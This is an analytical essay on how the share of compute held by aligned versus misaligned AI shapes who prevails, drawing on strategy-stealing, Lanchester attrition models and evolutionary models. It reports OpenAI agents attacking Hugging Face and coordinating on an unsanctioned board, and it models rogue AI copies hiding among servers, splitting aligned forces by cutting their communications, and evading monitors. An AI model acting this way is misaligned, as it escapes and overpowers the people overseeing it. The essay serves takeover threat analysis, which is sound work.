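# How the Share of Compute Held by Aligned and Misaligned AI Affects Who Prevails

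## What is being compared, and what counts as prevailing

Compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. Some AI systems do what the people responsible for them want, while others may come to pursue goals those people would reject. If both kinds run at once, they draw on the same limited stock of chips, so the share of compute each side holds is a rough measure of its strength. There is no agreement on how large a share the systems working for humans would need to prevail, and proposed answers range from a bare majority to nearly all of it.

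### The populations and their chips

In one hypothetical case, a developer has tens of thousands of copies of its newest model writing code and running experiments. A government agency uses another model to watch its networks, and hospitals and banks rent a third model from a cloud provider. One of these models developed goals in training that nobody intended, and a few of its copies now run on servers abroad that someone rents under a false name. All of these copies need chips around the clock, and none can use capacity that another is already using.

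Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, call such a group an AI population. Each member must be an active system that can help add more members, so a model file stored on a disk does not count. A controller and its dozen subagents count as one member if they act as one. Populations can already be large. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI recently had about 10,000 agents work simultaneously on a single mathematics problem.

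In July 2026, there was a small conflict with AI on both sides. During a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days and about 1,200 traded messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's security team used a different AI, the Chinese model GLM 5.2, to work through more than 17,000 entries in the attack logs, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026).

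An AI's human principals are the people or organisation it acts for. An aligned AI pursues what they want, including their continued control over it, while a misaligned AI pursues goals they would reject. *AI Integrity* (2026) similarly defines misaligned agents as systems that, during training, develop goals at odds with their developers' intentions. An aligned AI is not necessarily good, since an AI that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with that criminal.

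Any comparison of "the aligned side" with "the misaligned side" loses detail, because real systems will not fit neatly into two groups. The research group EleutherAI, in *Dynamical models of AI governability*, avoids the word "misaligned" because writers use it in so many senses, and instead scores each completed task as cooperative or uncooperative. A model that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks therefore adds to both counts. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats alignment as a number between 0 and 1, the weight an AI gives to human well-being relative to its own goal.

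A rogue AI is a misaligned AI running on compute that its developer no longer controls. A misaligned system need not be rogue, and it may well be most productive in its developer's own data centre, doing its assigned work. The July agents are a borderline case, because their message board was inside OpenAI's infrastructure but they also ran code on other companies' machines. A system can also go rogue without causing what policy writers call loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes that term from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves it for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A rogue copy on one rented server does not meet that definition, because the server's owner can shut it down.

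### Why compute is the yardstick, and what it misses

Chips do two jobs for an AI system. Training sets the model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data and correcting it, usually in a campaign of weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, and it uses capacity for as long as the model works. A side with spare chips can put them into either, so a lead in compute can become more workers now or better workers later. (How many workers a chip supports is a separate calculation.)

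Compute also has the advantage of being countable, unlike persuasion. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), most proposals to govern AI through its hardware assume that industrial-scale computation is concentrated, measurable, and held by identifiable providers. Chips differ in power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips that would do the same work.

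*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers a failure in which the authorities keep their legal powers, and perhaps even own the hardware, but have no independent way left to restore their control over what runs on it. On paper, their share of compute is unchanged. Compute therefore has to be counted by who controls it, and a data centre whose owner cannot stop the work inside it counts toward the other side's share.

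A side's share of compute leaves out much of its strength. Money can buy lawyers and factories as well as chips, and weapons can destroy a data centre however capable the software inside. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI operating at global scale would depend on data centres, networks, robots, production plants and electric power. Governments have legal authority over much of this, even if they run no AI. Human allies, such as voters or engineers with passwords, also matter, and an AI may be able to recruit them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes persuasion among the tasks that bring real power when done at an advanced level, alongside scientific research, engineering, and business, military and political strategy. Mohseni divides human leverage over AI into what the AI needs from people and what people could do to harm or hinder it. People can have both kinds of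 leverage without holding most of the compute.

Algorithmic efficiency is the easiest omission to correct. Effective compute is a side's compute multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use it. Suppose the aligned side holds 90 percent of the chips and the misaligned side 10 percent, but the misaligned side's algorithms get three times as much out of each chip. The effective split is then 90 to 30, or 75 percent to 25 percent, which reduces the aligned side's lead from ninefold to threefold.

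Timing is harder to include in the comparison. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use time as the unit in their model of whether the first power-seeking AI can disable all its rivals. The first AI succeeds if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the second AI's lag behind it plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes ten days to prepare, the lag is eight days and the defence takes four, the first AI can attack two days before the defence is ready. In this model, compute matters only through its effect on those three durations, so a large stock of chips doesn't help if it becomes available too late.

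### Shares and ratios

The same balance of compute can seem quite different when described as a share (one side's fraction of the total) or as a ratio (one side's amount divided by the other's). If the aligned side's share is *s* and the misaligned side has the rest, the ratio of aligned to misaligned compute is *s* / (1 − *s*).

| Split (aligned : misaligned) | Aligned share | Ratio | Doublings for the misaligned side to draw level* |
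|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90:10 | 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.2 |
| 99:1 | 99% | 99 to 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.9:0.1 | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10.0 |

*If the aligned side's compute stays fixed.

Raising the aligned share from 50 to 90 percent adds forty percentage points and multiplies the ratio by nine, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point and multiplies the ratio by ten. If the misaligned side can grow, it is therefore a mistake to treat the last two rows as practically the same because their shares are close. In the bottom row, the misaligned side has to double more than three extra times to catch up, which gives more warning.

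The table also assumes that every chip belongs to one of two teams. If the aligned side holds 60 percent of compute, the misaligned side holds 5 percent, and firms that stay out of the fight hold the rest, the ratio of aligned to misaligned compute is 12 to 1. The misaligned systems may not be one team either. EleutherAI doubts that uncooperative AI labour would necessarily form a coherent "team", and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans could keep some influence among many mostly unaligned superintelligences by joining coalitions, as small states do. In a 90:10 split, the aligned side has 9 times the compute of a single opponent, but 90 times the compute of each of ten equal opponents that don't help one another.

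### Four meanings of prevailing

Suppose the aligned side "wins". The word can mean at least four things, and writers often slide from one to another.

The most demanding form of prevailing is destroying the other side, which means eliminating every running copy and every stored copy that someone or something could restart. Gruetzemacher treats this as a separate stage of an emergency, after containment, and warns that a hostile system might leave dormant clones on scattered devices and return once emergency measures relax.

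Containing the other side is a less demanding standard for prevailing. Gruetzemacher accepts an AI surviving in a contained state, provided it cannot operate freely. Crawley and Tanaka describe containment in terms of population size, saying that a population shrinks as long as it loses members faster than it adds them. But containment has to last, so a side that has only contained its enemy must keep using resources to guard it.

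Avoiding a catastrophe is a different goal from both, because the fight itself can cause one. The top level of Gruetzemacher's response plan is to shut down power and production, despite catastrophic collateral damage, to prevent something worse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about long, indecisive wars between AI systems in which humanity is a "civilian casualty", even though many of the systems fighting are aligned. Humans could also lose the contest for power and still escape disaster. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe, and looks for conditions that could let humanity avoid it, such as competition between rival AIs for what humans produce.

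The fourth outcome is holding most of the long-run influence, meaning most of the say over what happens to the world's resources far into the future. Paul Christiano has this outcome in mind in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of influence. In the comments, Wei Dai pointed out that people, Dai included, confuse this claim with the stronger claim that capturing the influence would lead to an acceptable outcome, which it might not if people use their influence badly.

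Humans could also survive without influence. *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, imagines humans ending up like Native Americans in the modern United States, who have lost a conflict and have little access to power but are protected by the same laws as everyone else. The post reports an estimate of only about 5 percent for something like this working. Mohseni adds that a peaceful settlement can be a bad one, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. If failure would leave humans with half of their former well-being, they would prefer a deal that left them with 51 percent to no deal, even though they would still be much worse off than before AI.

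How favourable a given split of compute is to the aligned side depends on the outcome being measured. If influence simply follows compute, a 90:10 split gives the aligned side nine tenths of the influence, which is a clear win. The same split looks poor if the measure is containment. In EleutherAI's model, uncooperative systems start out doing 5 percent of AI labour, and anything above 10 percent counts as high risk, though EleutherAI calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary and applies it to labour rather than chips. If the aim is to destroy the misaligned AI, 90 percent may be far too little, because a single stored copy that escapes the search undoes the result.

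Whether a rogue AI can be contained or can cause a catastrophe may also depend on how much compute it has, not only on its share. Suppose an attack takes ten thousand chips. If the world has one million chips, a rogue AI with 0.1 percent of them has one thousand, too few for the attack. If the world has twenty million, the same 0.1 percent is twenty thousand, which is enough.

A small share can be enough for some purposes. In Mohseni's model, human well-being depends on the share of resources humans get multiplied by how productive AI has made those resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI, though the AI then gets the other nine tenths.

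### Six rival curves

A graph of this relationship would show the aligned side's share of compute, from none to all, on the horizontal axis and that side's success on the vertical axis. People hold six competing views of the curve, partly because they have different kinds of success in mind.

- Influence follows the share held, so the curve is a straight diagonal and 70 percent of the compute brings about 70 percent of the influence.
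- A majority wins by more than its share, so the curve is an S that climbs steeply around the halfway mark.
- The poorer side fights harder, putting more of what it has into the contest, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal and the weaker side does better than its share would suggest.
- Defenders need many times the attacker's resources, so the curve stays low well past the halfway mark and rises only once the aligned side holds a large multiple.
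- A small foothold can outgrow its containment, so the curve has a cliff near its right-hand edge, where a slightly larger misaligned share separates a population that dies out from one that keeps growing.
- Threats of destruction matter more than share, so the curve is nearly flat wherever the weaker side can credibly threaten harm that the stronger side will not accept.

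## The view that influence follows the share held

If influence follows the share held, the aligned side needs no special advantage. The main argument for this view rests on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can match whatever an unaligned AI of similar size does to gain influence. "Size" here covers every resource that brings influence, including money and land, so compute share is only a stand-in for it.

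Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans with their aligned AIs control the rest. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, each has as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group is also as effective at gaining influence, then by symmetry all 100 contestants should expect equal shares of it, which gives the unaligned AI 1 percent and the humans together 99 percent.

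### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and then receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares can't be negative and add up to one. They may depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so nobody has a built-in advantage.

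Taylor showed that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for any whole number *k* above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact is. Setting *k* to 100 gives the 99 percent case. In the proof, the majority splits into *k* − 1 groups, each as large as the minority, and each group draws its actions at random from the strategy the minority uses. By symmetry, each group expects the same share as the minority, so the minority can't expect more than 1/*k*. The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, and each needs only as much internal coordination as the minority has. This is useful because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

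Between those fractions, the guaranteed share is smaller than the coalition's share of the players. Sixty percent is between a half and two thirds, so the theorem guarantees a coalition of that size only half. A game with five players shows that it may get no more than that. Each player picks red or blue, and everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar into a pot, which the others split. Two allies pick different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents between them. If the payoffs are rescaled into shares of a fixed prize, the pair has 40 percent of the players and takes half. The gap is tiny near the top of the range, so it hardly matters at 99 to 1.

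In other games a majority can take far more than its share. In Taylor's example, only players who choose the most popular number divide the prize. A bare majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes almost everything, because outsiders have to guess the number. Copying therefore guarantees a minimum payoff only to a majority.

The theorem also simplifies what copying involves. The best way to gain resources depends on where a group is and what it already has, so repeating a rival's moves may be useless. As Taylor notes, the groups would have to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and it isn't obvious how.

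### Flexible influence, and who can copy whom

An AI that wants paperclips can start planning for them today, while humans don't yet know what they want in the very long run. Christiano therefore frames the assumption in terms of flexible influence, meaning influence whose holder can decide later how to use it. Money is flexible, while a factory that can make only paperclips is much less so. The assumption looks most plausible for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and send the profits to someone else.

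A majority can copy some strategies that a minority can't. Christiano's example is working preferentially with people who share one's values. A member of a 99 percent majority who does this can still work with almost everyone, while a member of a 1 percent minority loses almost every possible partner. Some strategies are hard even for a majority to copy. For example, a parliament's obscure rules might favour one set of values, and the only remedy might be to set up a different parliament.

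Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is mostly a claim about skill. The aligned AI should be as good at finding strategies as the unaligned one, so that it arrives at an equally good plan without having seen the other's. Despite the word "stealing", it does not need to watch its rival and then imitate it, which would be hopeless if the rival planned to strike first.

### Where copying breaks down

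Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and thinks the most important is alignment itself. If every sufficiently smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would help only people who want paperclips. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post, was unsure how the 99 percent case would come about. Shah mostly worries about worlds where people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned systems anyway, and expects those systems to hold most of the resources in such worlds. The 99 percent case makes more sense if people have mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned AIs appear through accident or malice.

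Human fragility is another problem, because aligned AI has to keep people alive, and an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten them with an engineered plague or the destruction of ecosystems they rely on. Christiano grants that machines are vulnerable too, since they depend on complex infrastructure. But an attacker may not need to hurt anyone. If an AI's goal is whatever a certain person wants, changing that person's mind redirects the AI. People could protect themselves against this by cutting off most contact with others, but many would refuse to live that way.

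Persuasion can also favour some values over others. It may be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of a subtle one. Those who hold the simple view can then recruit others, a strategy their opponents can't copy because their own view spreads less easily. Christiano considers this more important than fragility because it matters before powerful AI exists.

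Reckless agents have an advantage if the most productive strategies carry some risk of destroying the world. An agent indifferent to that outcome can use them, and a cautious one can't. (A minority might also threaten to destroy the prize unless it gets an even split, which a majority that values the prize can't imitate.)

Poor coordination weakens the argument less than one might expect, because Taylor's groups can act separately. But they must not fight each other. If 99 human groups spend half their resources fighting each other, the ratio of useful resources falls from 99:1 to 49.5:1. Each group must also be as united as a single AI with a single goal, and few human organisations of any size are.

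### Spending on other things

People care about more than their influence over the distant future, so they also spend on housing, health care and holidays, while an unaligned AI might invest everything it has in gaining that influence. Suppose the AI holds 1 percent of resources and invests all of it, and humans invest a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI then makes 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent, of the total investment. If influence is proportional to investment, the AI's share of influence is about nine times its share of resources.

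The same arithmetic gives very different results for other splits:

| Resources (human : AI) | AI's part if humans invest everything | If humans invest half | If humans invest a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90:10 | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 99:1 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 99.9:0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

If humans invest a tenth as large a share of their resources as the AI does, they lose their majority of the influence when they start with 90 percent of the resources, but stay well ahead when they start with 99 percent. To hold the AI to 1 percent of the influence at that rate of investment, humans would need about 99.9 percent of the resources.

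Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI. He counts only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term, and copying works as before from that smaller base. This is right if people set aside a fund for the future and reinvest all its returns, but not if they keep consuming most of the returns. Suppose humans start with 99 times the AI's holdings and both sides earn 10 percent a year. If the AI reinvests all its returns and humans reinvest a tenth of theirs, the AI's holdings grow by 10 percent a year and the humans' by 1 percent, and the AI draws level after about 54 years.

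Wei Dai called Christiano's treatment too glib. He argued that if people would decide on reflection that they should have cared far more about the long term, even a one-time loss could remove much of the future's potential value.

### Can an AI under human control keep up?

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people it works for and helps them stay in control. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that corrigibility makes an AI less competitive. People make mistakes and can't follow very subtle plans, so an AI that defers to them is held back by some of those limits, while an unaligned AI isn't. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A person may see that the opponent is taking better positions, but the only remedy is to let another AI choose every move purely to win.

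Christiano replied that a user's instructions can be much broader than Dai supposed. The user can ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure the user keeps control of it, without specifying a project such as starting a car company. If the user would expect a rival's resources to prove more useful, the AI serves the user best by going after the same resources. Dai was not satisfied, because he thought Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that such an AI is safe and on much broader ones to argue that it is competitive.

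Christiano's answer is persuasive about what people could ask for, but it accepts something like Dai's chess arrangement, in which the human sets the aim and the AI chooses the moves. Human control then depends on whether the human can notice a bad plan and reverse it, which a symmetry argument can't establish.

If supervision only makes the aligned side slower, a larger share can compensate. If safety checks halve the useful work the aligned side gets from each chip, a 99:1 split in compute becomes 49.5:1 in effective compute, which still leaves that side with 98 percent. A 60:40 split becomes 30:40, and the aligned side loses its majority.

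### How close to true is it?

Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption, and thinks it isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on. Shah agrees for the favourable case in which people have solved alignment, hold 99 percent of resources and aren't fighting among themselves, and expects them to keep at least 99 percent. They may also have a better option than copying, because a majority that size can coordinate to shut unaligned systems down.

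A later review praised the post's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion from it, that the assumption is mostly false. The reviewer thought the unaligned side would have enough tactical advantages to do better than its size suggests even in near-ideal conditions, and that the events of 2020 had made such conditions seem unlikely. Christiano's verdict was also a minority view among the 23 people who answered an informal poll attached to the post. Their median probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on was 28 percent, and only four gave a probability above 50 percent. The respondents selected themselves, so the poll is weak evidence about specialist opinion.

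Taylor's proof also assumes a prize of fixed size. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Dai argues that the real prize isn't fixed. One reply was that once alignment is solved, the total is nearly fixed for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources, except in a few cases, such as a physical catastrophe that destroys everything. Dai thinks space colonisation looks more like a tragedy of the commons, in which each side wastes resources by racing for more. Humans could then lose most of what they might have had, even if they won 99 percent of what remained.

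### Values that compete badly

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of waste from a harder problem. If everyone loses from a race, everyone has a reason to agree to stop it. But some values may be at a disadvantage even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Agents that wanted the galaxy for something else wouldn't do the same, and they couldn't bargain the locusts out of it because the locusts want to burn it.

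Milder versions are easier to picture, where one side may refuse to lie or cheat, or may stop to think about whether its plan causes suffering. Solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't remove these handicaps, since a well-aligned AI would have the same scruples. Carlsmith's main remedy is to stop competitors without such scruples from arising or growing, but he also finds that frightening, because it could require oppressive control over everyone.

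Mohseni models a similar worry, with AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Misaligned variants keep the share of resources that aligned ones leave to humans, so they spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as that share. For example, if aligned variants leave humans 10 percent, and monitors catch 80 percent of misaligned variants and take half of what they hold, the expected penalty is 40 percent. Misaligned variants then die out when they are rare.

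If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants become more common. With the numbers above, the tipping point is a misaligned share of 75 percent. If the monitors catch only 24 percent to begin with, the tipping point falls to about 17 percent. An aligned share of 80 percent would then shrink to zero, because the misaligned 20 percent is above the tipping point.

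In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), AI systems that neglect humans lose their help. Systems that share hardware and model weights can fail together, and humans may choose to restore the ones that have served them well. Helping humans then works as a kind of insurance, and selection can favour it despite its drawbacks. The effect vanishes if humans are poor at telling which systems helped them, or if AI systems become able to restore themselves. It can also vanish without new technology as the AI population grows, because limited human help is divided among more systems.

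Both models show that a 99 percent share may not last without continued effort, which the symmetry argument leaves out. But they assume that variants which keep more for themselves spread faster. At present, developers and customers strongly influence which AI models spread, and Mohseni counts their decisions to retire or abandon a model as penalties, so the results don't show that aligned AI's share is shrinking now.

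### What the argument needs

The symmetry argument depends on the two sides being about equally skilled and about equally willing to use whatever works, though it can hold despite some inequality in both. A handicap that makes each unit of the larger side's resources half as useful halves its effective advantage, and a side that starts 99 times as large can withstand a good deal of this. A scruple that rules out the winning strategy is worse, because a larger share doesn't make that strategy available. The majority would have to use its size to stop the other side from carrying it out. The argument also depends on neither side being able to get its way by threatening to ruin everything, since an AI may not need a large share to make that threat credible.

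## The view that a majority wins by more than its share: Lanchester's attrition laws

If two sides destroy each other's forces as well as compete for money and land, the majority may end up with far more than its original share. Each loss on the smaller side weakens its attacks, so the larger side suffers less and the gap widens as the fight goes on. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester put this into equations in a 1916 book about aircraft in warfare, and M. Osipov independently developed similar ones in Russia at about the same time. These equations are called attrition laws, and they describe how fast two fighting sides wear each other down. How much a majority gains depends on whether its members can see their targets and attack them together.

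### Aimed fire and the square law

Let *X* and *Y* be the number of fighters each side has left. Let *p* be the rate at which one *X* fighter destroys *Y* fighters, and *q* the rate at which one *Y* fighter destroys *X* fighters. If everyone can see the enemy and take aim, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

d*X*/d*t* = −*qY* and d*Y*/d*t* = −*pX*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *pX* d*X* = *qY* d*Y*. Integrating both sides shows that *pX*² − *qY*² stays constant throughout the fight. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its members multiplied by the square of their number, and the stronger side still has fighters when the other has none.

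If 90 units fight 10 equally effective ones, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays at 8,100 − 100 = 8,000. When the ten are gone, the majority therefore has √8,000, or about 89.4, units left, which is 99 percent of its original force. For the fight to be even, each of the ten would have to be 81 times as effective as each of the ninety.

The squaring occurs because, at the start, each member of the minority has nine opponents shooting at it, while each member of the majority has a ninth of one. Their individual risks therefore differ by a factor of 81. The lecture notes *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* give another example, with 1,000 rifles against 200 machine guns that each have 25 times a rifle's firepower. The machine guns have five times as much firepower in total, but five rifles can aim at each one, so it lasts a fifth as long as it would against a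 single rifle, and the fight is even.

### Blind fire, duels and the linear law

Now suppose neither side can see the other, and both fire into the area where they think the enemy is. A shell is more likely to hit someone if the area is crowded, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

d*X*/d*t* = −*qXY* and d*Y*/d*t* = −*pXY*

Dividing these gives *p* d*X* = *q* d*Y*, so *pX* − *qY* stays constant and each side's strength is proportional to its numbers. In the 90:10 fight, the majority ends with 80 fighters, or 89 percent of its force, and the minority needs nine times the individual quality to draw.

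One-to-one combat leads to the same law. In a narrow tunnel, the spare members of the larger side have to wait until one of their own falls, so the number of duels at any time equals the size of the smaller side. If the fighters are equally good, both sides suffer losses at the same rate.

In the equations for blind fire, the losing side's numbers shrink toward zero but never reach it, because the last few survivors are the hardest to hit.

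| Split | Majority's force left, linear law | Majority's force left, square law | Quality the minority needs, linear law | Quality the minority needs, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 4% | 28% | 1.04 times | 1.08 times |
| 60:40 | 33% | 75% | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| 90:10 | 89% | 99.4% | 9 times | 81 times |
| 99:1 | 99% | 99.99% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

If the fighters on both sides are equally good, the majority wins under either law. Under the square law, it loses far fewer fighters and can win even if its fighters are much worse than the enemy's. Both laws leave out luck, so 51 fighters always beat 49 equally good ones, and a graph of the probability of winning against share of the fighters would jump from zero to one at the halfway mark. Adding some luck turns the jump into an S-shaped curve.

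Under the square law, the value of an efficiency advantage depends on how a side uses it, so a single figure for effective compute is not enough to compare the two sides' strength. Suppose the majority runs 90 copies and the minority runs ten, but the minority's algorithms get three times as much out of each chip. If the minority uses this to run 30 copies, the majority's advantage in strength is 90² to 30², or 9 to 1. If it instead makes each of its ten copies three times as effective, the majority's advantage is 90² to 3 × 10², or 27 to 1. Under the linear law, the majority is ahead by 3 to 1 in both cases.

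### Beating a majority in pieces

The square law favors a majority only if it fights together. Suppose the ten can attack the ninety one group at a time, and no group can help another. If the majority is split into nine groups of ten, the minority still loses, because the first fight is ten against ten and destroys both sides. With *k* equal groups, each fight takes (90/*k*)² off the square of the minority's size, so beating all of them takes off 8,100/*k*. That square starts at 100, so the minority wins only if *k* is greater than 81. Against 100 groups, it would beat them all and still have about four of its ten members.

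Under the linear law, dividing the majority's forces makes no difference, because the minority still loses one unit for each one it destroys.

This adds a condition to Taylor's argument that a 99 percent majority can split into 99 groups that don't coordinate. If a 1 percent minority attacks those groups in turn, the first one matches its force and stops it. Smaller groups would be in much more danger. If the 99 percent were divided among 99,000 organisations, each with a thousandth of the minority's force, then under the square law the minority could destroy them one by one and keep 95 percent of its force.

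A minority may be able to split up the majority's forces. Some slave-making ants release chemicals that turn a nest's massed defence into a series of duels, according to *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*. Misaligned AI systems might achieve a similar effect by cutting communications between aligned systems or making them distrust each other's messages.

### When only one side can hide

Both of Lanchester's laws treat the two sides alike. S. J. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, mixed the two. A hidden side *H* can see its targets and aim at them, while an exposed side *R* has to fire blind:

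d*R*/d*t* = −*aH* and d*H*/d*t* = −*bRH*

Here *a* is the rate at which one hidden fighter destroys exposed ones, and *b* is the rate at which one exposed fighter hits any particular hidden one. Dividing the equations gives *bR* d*R* = *a* d*H*, so the fight is even when *bR*² = 2*aH*. If ten ambushers face 100 regulars and *a* is a thousand times *b*, the ambushers win with five survivors.

As an example of what *b* could mean for software, suppose ten rogue copies are hidden among a million servers. Each copy can disable one of the ninety aligned systems every ten days, while the aligned systems search for the copies by checking servers at random. The fight is about even if each aligned system can check 250 servers a day. At 25 servers a day, the aligned side would need about 283 systems for an even fight, and at 2,500 it would need about 28.

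Numbers still matter a great deal in this model, since doubling the searchers helps the exposed side as much as making each searcher four times as fast. But a side that already has 90 percent of the compute can't triple its numbers, while a better search method might easily be ten or a hundred times as fast. Beyond some point, improving the search is therefore more promising than adding searchers. The hidden side can also slow the search by spreading into more places. If the rogue copies could be on any of ten million servers rather than one million, each searcher would have to check ten times as many per day for the same result.

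Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could beat a larger, better-armed defending army, and that the army could respond by changing its weapons, tactics and group sizes. The model assumes that the guerrillas stay hidden while they attack. If every attack reveals the attacker's position, the army can aim its fire too, so the square law applies again and the smaller side loses badly. A rogue AI whose attacks revealed its position would have to choose between staying safe and doing damage.

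### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) fitted the aimed-fire equations, with an added term for reinforcements, to American troop numbers and reported a good match. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the exercise by computer and measured fit with R², which is 1 when a model reproduces the data perfectly. R² was 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as when disease kills more soldiers than combat does.

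The square law's high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has daily figures for the Japanese force. We know only that it began with 21,500 soldiers and ended near zero, so a modeller can assume whatever Japanese losses in between best fit the American figures. Stymfal found that a wide range of other equations also scored above 0.99. The estimated effectiveness of the soldiers also depends on the law chosen. In Stymfal's fits, a Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American under the square law, but about equally effective under the linear law.

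Researchers have daily figures for both sides in two other battles of the Second World War, the German offensive in the Ardennes and the tank battle at Kursk. For the Ardennes, Jerome Bracken found that the linear law best fitted ten days of data. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. In an analysis of Kursk that counted only the units fighting each day, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29.

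*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) suggests why these results conflict. Several versions of the equations fit about equally well, and none fits very well, so small choices about which days to include or how to count a tank can change which version fits best. When researchers split Kursk into phases such as attack and withdrawal, all three laws reached an R² of about 0.8. But a model that used only the average losses in each phase did equally well, so the laws added little.

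*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reports that when the Soviet army at Kursk had a larger numerical advantage, it lost more soldiers for each German soldier lost, the opposite of what the square law predicts. One possible explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses. Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders do this but doubt that it explains the pattern.

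The weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day at Kursk, multiplied by Soviet numbers, tracked Soviet losses closely, with a correlation of 0.89. That is roughly what the linear law would predict if ammunition stood in for shooters. But in Lanchester's equations, twice as many soldiers do twice as much shooting, and for most of the battle the amount of ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to how many German soldiers were there.

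*Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that a single square law with constant rates didn't fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War either. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, found no significant difference between battles of 1600–1900 and those of 1904–1991 in how losses related to force ratios. A difference would be expected if modern weapons had made concentrated fire more important. Altering the equations can improve the fit. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cut the error for early German losses at Kursk from 7 percent to under 0.5 percent, though a closer fit to two past battles doesn't show that the new equation would predict another.

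The square law may have a poor record partly because a campaign is a series of fights rather than one big one. Bracken expected the square law to hold when both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law when a campaign consists of many small engagements in which the larger army often has no local advantage. The equations also omit retreat, as the defence analyst Joshua Epstein has complained, and they assume that outnumbering an enemy never brings diminishing returns.

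### Termites, ants and video-game knights

Unlike historians, biologists can set the number of fighters on each side. Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, staged 27 battles in small dishes, with 40 termites against 10 or 25 against 25. The larger army's advantage was smaller than the square law predicts. Video recordings showed that each termite killed more effectively when nestmates were nearby. This suggests that the larger army's advantage came from cooperation, which Lanchester's equations don't include.

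Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, had already given reasons to expect a weaker effect. Animals fight at close quarters, so an animal's strength protects it as well as hurting its enemy, whereas a rifle doesn't shield the soldier who fires it. And once two attackers have hold of a victim, more attackers may add little.

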